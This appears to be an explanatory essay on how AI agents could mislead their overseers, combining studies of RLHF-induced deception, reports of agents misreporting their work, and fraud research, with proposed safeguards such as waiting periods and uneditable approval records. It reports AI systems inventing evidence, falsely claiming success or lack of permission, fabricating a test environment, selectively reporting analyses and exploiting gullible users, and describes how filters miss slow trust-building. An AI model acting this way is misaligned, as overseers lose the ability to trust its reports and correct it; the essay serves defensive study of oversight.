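In these experiments, researchers told the AI which way to sway people. Two studies from 2024 tested whether training with human feedback could produce misleading behaviour that nobody requested. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, the training rewards the first model for producing them.

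In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

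| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of people's judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

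Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the judges thought of. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but made more mistakes.

The study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to deceive their evaluators, but it has largely lost its value as evidence for that claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result by making the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.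 Their critique does not question that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The bugs also do not change the fact that the human judges accepted the models' wrong answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). One chatbot was supposed to book travel, but its booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to rate the chatbot badly for mentioning it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

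In a therapy setting, the researchers made some of the simulated users gullible, so that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its average behaviour therefore looked fine, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

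Attempted remedies had mixed results. When another AI model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

Simulated users can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour, but the paper argues that a small minority would be enough. It also notes that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it. An overseer who has worked with one agent for months is easier to exploit than a paid rater if the agent keeps notes about earlier sessions and the developer trains on the overseer's approvals. An organisation can change either condition.

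### Misreporting in current use

An AI system can give an overseer a false or incomplete account of its work without any special training setup. The engineer Dan Luu describes a case from 2025 in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. The agent named several changes that could not have caused the bug, then a plausible one that it said a test had confirmed. Luu asked for a video from the normal test environment. The agent replied that it lacked permission, which was untrue, and offered a video from a different environment. That video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and got a different result, because the agent had built an artificial environment that produced the expected failure.

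This is one anecdote about a model that newer ones have replaced, but it shows how an overseer who asks for proof might receive apparently good proof. When KPMG asked Wirecard for evidence, Wirecard similarly supplied forged papers. Luu found the problem by running the software outside the agent's control. The next change the agent named was the right one, and Luu thought the work had still saved a lot of time. This helps to explain why people keep using agents that have misled them.

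*Inference after coding agents* (November 2026) provides more systematic evidence. Agents repeatedly carried out an analysis from a well-known study of minimum wages and employment. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. The agents' reported p-values bunched just below that threshold, mainly because the agents tried different versions of the analysis, including different measures of employment. The behaviour varied with the model and the context, and the paper also found that the quality of agents' analyses had improved rapidly. An overseer would see a competent analysis with a significant result, and could check every line of code without learning that other reasonable versions had produced no significant result. A complete list of the versions tried, taken from the system's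 logs rather than the agent's summary, would reveal those other versions.

None of this establishes that an agent meant to deceive anyone. Human researchers also search for significant results, often without noticing, and an agent may have picked up the habit from their papers. A pattern of errors is better evidence than any single false report. If the errors help and hurt the agent's case about equally often, carelessness is the likely explanation. If they nearly always make approval easier, something in training probably rewarded approval, though the system need not have a plan. The evidence of manipulation would be stronger if an agent described the same work accurately to an overseer who can open the logs and inaccurately to one who can't. Williams and colleagues saw their chatbots treat different users differently in simulation, but the minimum-wage analyses show only that the errors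 went in a favourable direction.

Careless errors and misreports that depend on the reader call for different checks. Careless errors turn up throughout an agent's work, so a random sample will find them at roughly their true rate. Misreports that depend on the reader will be concentrated where nobody looks, so the sample has to include work that overseers normally approve without checking, and the agent must not be able to tell which items somebody will check.

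### How serious is the threat?

A sceptic can accept these findings and still doubt that AI systems could reliably manipulate overseers who expect it. Neither Anthropic's analysts nor the people choosing fitness trackers knew that their adviser had an aim of its own. The analysts also had little reason to resist, since both options were defensible, the farms were fictional and the agent was generally good at the job. Following its advice may have been a sensible way to save effort. The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation, which had a clear standard to meet. The most alarming result about training has held up poorly under scrutiny, and the study of gullible users involved no human users.

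These are good objections to any claim that overseers are helpless, but they are less reassuring than they seem, because expecting errors did not by itself enable the judges hired by Wen and colleagues to find them. The judges knew that some answers were wrong and earned more for spotting them, yet even before the disputed training they accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs in the comparison. The time limits were tight, however, and the comparison covered only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, which were probably harder than average.

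A warning also has to describe the right tactic. Overseers who have been told to expect lies will look for lies, but the agent in Anthropic's trial didn't need to lie. It would be more useful to warn them to expect a one-sided case on questions that seem too small to argue about. It is unknown whether that would reduce the 86%, but repeating the trial with half of the participants warned would be a fairly easy way to find out.

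An AI system may not need to persuade its overseers reliably if it can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to win a wrong approval has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of leading someone to notice and stop the system. If the attempts continue until one or the other happens, the system has a 20% chance (5 in 25) of getting its approval first. If overseers notice and report only 1% of attempts, that chance rises to 83% (5 in 6), even though the overseers are no easier to persuade. An organisation that can't make its staff harder to persuade can still reduce the system's chances by making odd requests easy to report and having someone read the reports.

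## Time pressure

Fraudsters hurry people on purpose, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* includes false urgency among the manipulative cues it looks for in AI systems. But overseers can also run short of time when nobody is rushing them. The judges in the experiments by Wen and colleagues had only three minutes to assess each answer in the reading task, so some of their mistakes may have come from the time limit rather than the AI's arguments.

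### What a deadline does to a decision

Suppose an agent asks at 4.40 p.m. for permission to change a supplier's bank details before the 5 p.m. payment run. With more time, the overseer would find out who had asked for the change, look up the supplier's phone number and call to confirm the new account.

The deadline first narrows the overseer's attention. Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get a click or a password. People reading them focus on the urgent parts and tend to overlook the source, grammar and spelling, according to the review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*. People short of time also compare options on fewer features. The overseer sees "5 p.m." and a familiar supplier's name, and may miss that the new details came from an unfamiliar address.

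People then rely on familiar rules instead of analysis. The review cites a proposal that under time pressure the quality of an argument matters less, while the apparent credibility of its source and the behaviour of other people matter more. Overseers of AI agents already have such rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced developers who assume that a coding agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The overseer in the example might assume that a payment request is fine because this agent's earlier ones always were.

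By now checking looks like the worse option. According to the request, the payment will be late if it isn't made within 20 minutes. The benefit of a phone call is uncertain, since on most days the call would only confirm the request. The SEC's Washington examiners made a similar comparison when they decided that Madoff's trading data would take too long to review. Auditors routinely face the same choice because they work to time budgets that set how many hours each part of an audit should take. An hour over budget appears on that week's timesheet, but a skipped test may never be discovered.

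### What the experiments found

Some experiments limit how long people have to decide, and others change how urgent a message sounds. The results for limited time are more straightforward. In *Email fraud*, people judging emails under time pressure made fewer correct decisions than people without it. The effect was fairly small, but it replicated an earlier result. No participant classified every email correctly, so extra time would not have removed all the errors.

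The evidence on urgent wording is mixed. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises several experiments in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to employees or students.

| Recipients | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Authority and urgency | Both raised clicks, authority by more |
| 2,624 students | Influence tactics, in 64 conditions | Scarcity raised responses, as did liking, social proof and reciprocity; authority lowered them |
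| 7,225 students | Eight conditions, including a threat about course registration | 37.3% clicked after the threat, against an average of 13.3% |
| 474 students | The emotions in the message | Arousal had no significant effect; positive feeling and uncertainty raised clicks |

Course registration matters to nearly every student, so how much of the response was due to urgency can't be determined from the 37.3% figure. Authority raised clicks among employees and lowered them among students, which suggests that these effects depend heavily on the setting. An organisation shouldn't use any of these figures to estimate how its own overseers would respond.

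Urgency also puts some people on their guard. When readers in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) mentioned urgency or pressure in explaining whether they trusted an email, 52.4% of the mentions were reasons to trust it and 47.6% were reasons not to. One reader said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another asked, "Why must this be urgent?" In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), eight of 25 participants brought up urgent wording in text messages, and most of them said it made them less likely to click. People may misjudge what influences them, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. But if the reports are roughly right, an average effect near zero could combine two opposite reactions. If urgency made half of a team 10 percentage points more likely to approve a bad request and the other half 10 points less likely, a trial would show no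 overall effect, yet a system that learned who was in the first half could exploit them.

A Stanford-led team tested whether strong emotion in general makes people easier to defraud (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017, *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*). They randomly assigned 231 adults to play one of three versions of a computer game for money. In the exciting version, players lost a large sum early in each round and then gradually won money while hearing sounds such as applause. In the upsetting version, they won early and then lost money while hearing boos and buzzers. The calm version had small stakes and no sounds. After each round, players rated an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had designated as misleading.

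Excited and upset players said they were more likely to buy the products than calm players did, but they did not find the advertisements more believable. If this carries over to oversight, asking hurried overseers whether they believe a request would not reveal the problem, because the pressure would make them readier to act on the request without making them believe it more.

The result is weaker than it first appears. The main analysis included only people whose emotions had changed as intended, about 55% of those in the exciting and upsetting versions. Selecting people after random assignment partly undoes the benefit of randomizing, since those who react strongly to a game may also differ as shoppers. The effect was smaller in the full sample. The study also measured only stated intentions, and it used a game to arouse people rather than a deadline to hurry them.

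### False deadlines and real ones

A deadline is false if it does not exist or if missing it has no serious consequence. An AI system might tell its overseer that a supplier's price expires tonight, or that customers will lose service unless a change goes through within the hour. The claim could be a deliberate tactic, a mistake or a habit of phrasing, and in each case the overseer can respond by checking it.

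A real deadline is harder to deal with than a false one because checking it confirms that it is real. Suppose a website's security certificate expires at midnight, and an agent asks for permanent administrator access to the server so that it can renew the certificate. Anyone can confirm the expiry date in a browser, but the date only justifies a renewal tonight, not permanent access. Requests can also arrive when they are less likely to be checked carefully. In one con that Stajano and Wilson describe, the fake car park attendant started work as soon as the real one left for a break. An overseer might similarly receive an unusual request just before a release cutoff, or when the colleague who knows the system best is on holiday.

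Four checks cover most cases:

1. Find the deadline in a place the agent can't write to, such as the bank's published cutoff times or the supplier's own website.
2. Ask whoever would bear the harm what happens if the deadline passes. Often there is another payment run in the morning.
3. Look in the logs for when the agent first had the information. If it had the expiry date for three weeks and asked at 11 p.m., the overseer should find out why before granting anything beyond the renewal.
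4. Look for a smaller or reversible step that meets the deadline. In the certificate example, a person could renew it, or the agent could have access that ends at 1 a.m.

These checks can be quick. One reader in *Engineered Persuasion* would normally look for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking the link in an email. Checking Teams takes seconds and uses a channel independent of the email.

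### Overload without a deceiver

Time pressure can build up without any deception, as it has at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It estimates that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

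*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives estimates by department. Reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, where a week has only 168 hours. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours comes to more than six million words.

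Nobody needs to read all of this output, much of which is presumably intermediate work. But the estimates don't include time for thinking about the text or checking it. Most of the output will go unread, so someone has to choose which parts people see. If the agent chooses, by writing a summary, a busy overseer is unlikely to notice what it left out. The organisation would keep control of the choice if people instead read a random sample of the logs, plus every action of certain risky types.

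Managers can make the pressure worse by measuring only agents' idle time. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible. Idle time is easy to measure and makes a careful reviewer look like an obstacle. An agent that waits an hour may cost very little, and Hochstein points out that Anthropic's paper never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

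The agents also signal urgency badly. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they have a bleeding finger. If every request sounds urgent, overseers can tell almost nothing from the wording about which to answer first. They could rank requests by the type of action and the harm a delay would do, rather than by tone.

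Repeated requests lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some people tire sooner than others, but the size of the queue limits how carefully anyone can check. An overseer with 60 requests and three hours has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the overseer can do at most 18, and checking all 60 would take another seven hours. Telling the overseer to be more careful won't fix that shortage, but the organisation can reduce the number of requests, add overseers or decide openly which 18 to check.

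### A wait that the requester cannot shorten

The main defence against a false or exploited deadline is a waiting period that the requester cannot shorten. If the overseer cannot release a payment before tomorrow, there is no point in pressing for it today. The wait also gives the overseer time to check the request through an independent channel.

British banks could previously warn a customer about a suspected fraud but generally had to carry out a valid instruction, as Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. Since 30 October 2024, the UK Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* has allowed the payer's bank to delay a sterling payment within the UK. The bank may do so if, by the end of the business day after it receives the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty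 by someone other than the payer led to the payment. It must use the delay to contact the customer or another relevant party, and must decide whether to make the payment by the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful. It must also pay any charges and interest that the delay causes, even if the payment eventually goes ahead.

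The delay comes after the customer authorises the payment but before the money moves, so it can protect someone who has already been deceived. Organisations could likewise delay an agent's action after an overseer approves it, so that the overseer or a colleague has time to cancel it. They could also copy the rule on charges by absorbing any losses the delay causes and not blaming the overseer for them.

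But the British delay depends on suspicion, and a hurried overseer is less likely to become suspicious. A fixed wait for actions that are hard to reverse avoids this weakness. It could apply to paying new accounts, widening permissions, deleting data and publishing software.

There is little direct evidence that waiting periods work. Kircanski and colleagues advise people to put off big purchases until the next day, but they did not test a delay. In their experiment, the excitement faded during the second half of the session, but its effect on buying intentions did not drop significantly. Their groups of 20 to 26 people may have been too small to show a drop. Waiting will also do little for people with a settled false belief. Stajano and Wilson note that a con involving a fake winning lottery ticket usually takes days or weeks in real life, with new proof at each meeting. Somebody should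 therefore have to complete a task during the delay, such as ringing the supplier, before the action goes ahead.

An organisation can compare the cost of waiting with the likely benefit. Suppose a one-day hold costs £200 in lost work, a wrong approval costs £100,000, and a check during the hold catches 30% of the bad requests that an overseer has approved. The hold then prevents an average loss of £300 per request if one approved request in 100 is bad, but only £30 if one in 1,000 is. It is worth its cost when more than one in 150 is bad. The cost should fall over time, because people who know about the hold can have their agents submit requests a day earlier. Last-minute requests would then become rarer and easier to notice.

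Some emergencies are real, and an organisation should not wait a day to act while an intruder is copying customer records. It can list in advance the protective actions that need no wait, such as disconnecting a server, pausing payments or restoring the last reviewed version of a program. Switching off monitoring should not be on the list, however alarming the reason given. For anything else, a second person could lift the hold after confirming the emergency through an independent channel. The staff rota should determine who that is, so that the agent cannot pick the most obliging colleague. Emergency permissions should end automatically within hours. Unanswered requests should lapse, since automatic approval would let an agent succeed by waiting for a busy day.

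Someone should also review every exception on the next working day and keep a count. If an agent's emergencies rise from one a month to ten, the team may be planning its work badly, or the emergency route may have become the easiest way to avoid the wait. The reviewer should be able to tell which from the agent's logs, because they record how long the agent knew about each problem before asking for help.

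## Invented shared history and slowly built trust

A waiting period helps only if the overseer uses it to check the right thing, and people seldom check what they think they already know. Some fraudsters exploit this by referring to a made-up agreement as if both sides remembered it. Others build a real history by behaving well for weeks before making the request the fraud depends on.

### Fraud inside a real correspondence

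In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier, colleague or executive and gets an employee to send money or data. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, ranks it second by money lost, after investment fraud. CyberScoop puts the losses at almost $3.05 billion, mostly in wire transfers. According to Trendflows, the law firm McDonald Hopkins counted 24,768 complaints, so the average loss was about $123,000.

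These emails usually come from a hacked account or a forged address, according to the email security company dmarcian. A criminal with access to a supplier's mailbox can read its correspondence and reply in the same thread. Suppose a builder has invoiced a school for £60,000, and an email from the builder's real account mentions the new bank details they discussed last week. The job, the invoice and the sender's address are genuine, but the discussion never happened and the new account is the criminal's. The school's bookkeeper would have to doubt that the discussion happened before thinking to ring the builder.

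Several things discourage that doubt. People have to take most of a conversation's background for granted, so they focus on whatever is new or needs an answer. The bookkeeper may handle dozens of invoices a week and only vaguely remember each call. Questioning whether the discussion happened also means suggesting that a business partner made it up. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her work on false memories, told The Atlantic for *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that hiding a falsehood in a question about something else is among the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

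### How a false background becomes a memory

Loftus and colleagues tried this with a chatbot in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024). They showed 200 people a silent film of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was whether there was a security camera outside the shop where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some people answered in a written survey, some to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some to a generative chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and elaborate on them. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then answered questions about what the film had shown, and again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

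| Questioning after the film | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ reliably in their effects, so the chat format alone probably made little difference. The generative chatbot's extra effect more likely came from its feedback, which told people that their wrong answers were correct and added details. An agent would give similar feedback if it thanked an overseer for confirming a plan and then built on the answer. The control group's errors almost doubled in a week without any misleading questions, so an overseer's memory of last week's decisions is a poor check even when nobody has tried to distort it.

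An AI could give its overseer a false background in a written summary as easily as in conversation. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, compared summaries with conversations in an experiment on 180 people who had read a short article. Talking to a misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the paper's abstract, a misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was too small to distinguish from chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Even if a false summary creates no false memories, it still misleads an overseer who acts on it.

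People can also let false claims about their own decisions go unchallenged. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers, as graders do, and to explain some of their choices. In four of the 20 comparisons, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They raised no objection in 91% of these 200 cases. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that many people who seem to miss such a swap have noticed it. But an overseer who doubted an agent's claim without saying so would not stop the agent from acting.

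Even people who object may not suspect deception. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and secretly altered three of each person's written answers about it. Participants accepted 39% of the changes and corrected the rest, but only eight people suspected that someone had tampered with their answers. The others blamed themselves. "I was sloppy when I filled this out," one said, and apologised. When participants later answered again from memory, their answers had moved in the false direction for 68% of the changes they had accepted, while only 19% of the untouched answers changed. The second test came within minutes, so some people may only have wanted to seem consistent. An overseer who reads a false account of an earlier decision could likewise assume they had been unclear, correct the account and report nothing.

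Working closely with an AI can also confuse people's memories of who did what. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested 184 people, who thought up solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants correctly remembered whose idea it was about 92% of the time if they had done both steps alone. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written it up, the figure was 38%, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. When the topic was familiar, they also falsely remembered working on about 39% of solutions they had never seen. An overseer who has planned a project with an agent for days may therefore sincerely remember proposing a step that the agent proposed, or approving one that nobody discussed.

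Warnings do not seem to solve the problem. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people who received a warning noticed altered choices sooner but not more often. Participants caught 18.9% of the alterations immediately and 60.9% at some point. Noticing an alteration later does little to help an overseer if the agent has already acted.

### Claimed approvals and restated plans

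Suppose that on Monday an overseer approves copying a company's customer records to a new system. On Thursday the AI agent asks whether to delete the old records before or after the weekly backup, and claims in passing that on Tuesday the overseer agreed to the deletion. To the overseer, this looks like a question about timing, but either answer allows the deletion.

A series of summaries can have the same effect more gradually. For example, an agent's Tuesday report might list deleting the old records among the agreed tasks. The overseer approves the next step without disputing the list, and Wednesday's report repeats it. By Thursday, several documents describe the deletion as agreed, all written by the agent.

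The agent may have invented the agreement, but there are other explanations. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents often work from summaries of earlier conversations. A summary can turn a suggestion into a decision or omit a condition such as "if the tests pass". An outsider may also have planted the claim. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* explains that false information can stay in an agent's memory for months. Or the agent may be right, and the overseer may have forgotten.

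A record of Tuesday's decisions that the agent cannot edit will show whether anyone approved the deletion, which is enough to decide the request. Checking it catches both inventions and honest errors, so the overseer doesn't need to work out which of these happened before answering.

The cause matters afterwards, when the developer has to decide whether to repair the agent's memory, look for an intruder or investigate the agent for manipulation. As with other misreports, errors are more worrying when they nearly always favour the agent. Any count of errors should include times when the agent asked again for a permission it already had, because an honest error that disadvantaged the agent would usually take that form.

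### Decision records that the agent cannot edit

The software that handles approvals should write the record itself when a person decides. Each entry needs the exact action, its limits and conditions, the approver's name, the time and an expiry date. An entry drafted by the agent is just another of the agent's summaries. In a study by Stille and colleagues, participants accepted false answers that appeared on a form they had filled in themselves. A record that an agent could alter might therefore be worse than no record, because people would trust it more than they trust the agent.

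When an agent refers to an earlier approval, the software should find the entry and show its original wording beside the new request. In the example, the overseer would see Monday's permission to copy the records next to a request to delete them. If there is no matching entry, the overseer should treat the request as new, even if they think they remember agreeing to it. A spoken approval should count only after the person who gave it has entered it. Automatic lookup takes the overseer almost no time, so it should be more reliable on a busy day than an instruction to be vigilant.

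Little direct evidence exists on quoting approvals from a record. The closest is a second experiment by Wu, who had 15 AI models choose between other models' answers and then falsely told them they had preferred the answer they hadn't chosen. Nine of the 15 almost always rejected the false claim when they could still see their earlier reasoning. When they could see only their choice, without the reasoning, four models accepted the claim far more often, and one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason to record a short explanation with each approval. It also suggests that an AI system that screens requests for an overseer needs to see the original decisions.

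A record of past choices does not protect against pressure to change them. When Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

An approval can also be too vague to apply, even when it is quoted accurately. Permission to "clean up the old system", for example, might or might not cover deleting its records. Entries should name the files, the maximum amount and the end date. Where possible, access controls should enforce those limits so that an overseer who misreads the scope does not extend it by accident.

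### Trust built up over weeks

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor did two years of real, useful work, so a protected record would not have exposed them. Romance-baiting scammers also build a real relationship, spending weeks becoming someone's friend or partner before recommending a fake investment. The FBI recorded $929 million in losses to confidence and romance fraud in 2025, and its much larger total for investment fraud probably includes some romance-baiting losses.

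Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, studied how these scams work and whether AI could run them. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking whom the gangs had forced to work, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The paper divides the fraud into three stages:

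- Hook: workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, and move the others to private messaging apps.
- Line: for weeks or months, workers write to the target every day, offer emotional support and mention their own financial success.
- Sinker: a senior specialist takes over and persuades the target to put money into a fake investment platform.

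In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, finding targets and earning their trust. AI already helps with this work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for instance to translate messages or draft replies.

Workers start with small requests. They gently tell the target when to eat or sleep, as if out of concern, which gets the target used to doing as they ask. The fake platform often lets people withdraw a small profit before the pressure to invest more begins. When one victim refused for a long time to invest, the scammer praised this caution, asked only for help managing his own account, and gradually drew the victim in. These interviews show that fraudsters use small first requests, but not how much those requests add to their success.

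### The seven-day experiment

The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could carry out the Line stage. Twenty-two people exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had instructions to deny being an AI, and added typing errors and delays to its messages. Both followed an agenda the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks.

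Participants trusted the AI agent more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007). They also sent it most of their messages, and several praised it as a caring listener. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About 46% (ten people) did so for the agent and 18% (four people) for the human.

The result shows that an AI agent can win a stranger's trust and co-operation in a week, but the comparison with humans is less certain than the percentages suggest. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The paper calls the gap significant but gives no p-value. Because everyone received both requests, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the agent's. The human partners were also not real scammers, who have months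 of practice.

Applying the result to oversight requires further caution. Overseers know they are dealing with an AI, while participants had no reason to guard against one. Installing a free app is also much less risky than approving a large payment. No partner made the request on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much the week of conversation contributed. The agent's advantage was clearest in emotional trust. Ratings of the partners' reliability did not differ significantly, and trust in reliability matters most in an overseer's work.

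A friendly manner could still affect how overseers treat mistakes. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, a casual apology was enough to restore the conversation. An overseer who likes working with an agent may similarly excuse a lapse that they would investigate in a less pleasant agent. Overseers could avoid this by counting lapses in the log without reading the apologies.

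Gressel and colleagues also found that screening messages one at a time misses slow trust-building. They ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them, because the individual messages were friendly and harmless. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams. Screening an agent's messages to its overseer would have the same gap unless it also tracked how the agent's requests changed over weeks.

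### One large request after a clean record

An overseer will rarely see anything like a romance. An AI system is more likely to make 200 routine requests, all accurate and harmless, and then ask the overseer to pay £500,000 to a new supplier.

The clean record is good evidence against carelessness. If 200 requests contained no errors, the true error rate for similar requests is probably below 1.5%. But the payment differs from those requests because more is at stake. An agent that behaves well only when little is at stake would have produced the same 200 good requests as a reliable one, so the overseer cannot tell from the record which kind of agent is asking. Some of the record may also come from an earlier model that the developer has replaced.

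The overseer should therefore decide how closely to check a request by its stakes, not by the requester's past. Suppose the overseer believes that only one request in 1,000 is bad. The expected loss is then £500 on the £500,000 payment and 5p on a £50 payment, so a reliable £40 check is worth making on the large payment but not on the small one. Even if the clean record convinced the overseer that only one request in 10,000 was bad, the expected loss on the large payment would be £50, which is still more than the check costs.

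Organisations give more freedom to employees with good records, and checking everything an agent does would waste the time it is supposed to save. A good record can therefore reasonably earn an agent lighter checks on small, reversible actions, which is where most of the time goes. Large actions should still be checked, just as a finance director with 20 years' service may still need a second signature. The organisation can set the level of checking in advance, based on how much money an action involves, how hard it is to reverse, how many people it affects and whether it widens the agent's own permissions. The overseer then doesn't have to decide, in the middle of a good working relationship, whether asking for proof would seem distrustful.

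Fixed levels still allow requests to grow in small steps. An agent might ask to read one folder, then all the folders, then to edit them, and finally to edit them without review. Each request looks modest compared with the last, so the overseer should compare it with the access the agent had at the start. Payments need a running total for the same reason. If the threshold for a full check is £5,000, ten payments of £4,900 to one new supplier in a month should get the same check as a single payment of £49,000.

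## Blocking verification

Deciding in advance which requests need a full check does little good if the overseer never makes the check, or makes it through a source that only repeats the agent's claim. Authorised fraud usually depends on one of these two failures. The fraudster's story tends to include a claim that an outsider knows is false. For example, the bank knows that the customer's account is safe, and the police know that they have opened no case. Until the money leaves, one phone call to that outsider would end the fraud, so the fraudster has to prevent the call or be the one who answers it.

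A fraud gets harder to hide the longer it runs. Suppose a victim who talks freely has a 10% chance each week of mentioning the matter to someone who recognises the scam. The fraud would then have only about a 10% chance of lasting five months, or about 22 weeks. A fraudster who plans to come back for more money therefore needs the victim to keep quiet.

### Safe-account scams

In a safe-account scam, a caller posing as the victim's bank or the police says that criminals have got into the victim's account, and tells the victim to move the money to a "safe account" that the caller controls. Some callers posing as police recruit the victim into a supposed undercover investigation of the bank's branch. UK Finance counted 6,016 cases of police and bank impersonation in 2025, with losses of £55.5 million. That is about £9,200 a case, four times the average for authorised fraud.

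Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) describes an 85-year-old customer who lost £188,000 to a caller posing as a police officer. He told her to buy gold bars, claiming they carried evidence. She made eight purchases over five months, and a man she took for an undercover officer collected the bars. The caller had told her not to contact her bank or talk to anyone, saying this could cause problems for the investigation. Real investigations need secrecy, so the instruction would not have sounded strange.

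Other callers warn victims that their own bank is part of the fraud, and coach them to lie if a bank worker asks about the payment. This undermines one of the bank's best defences, because when the worker does ask, the victim sees what the caller predicted and may trust the caller more.

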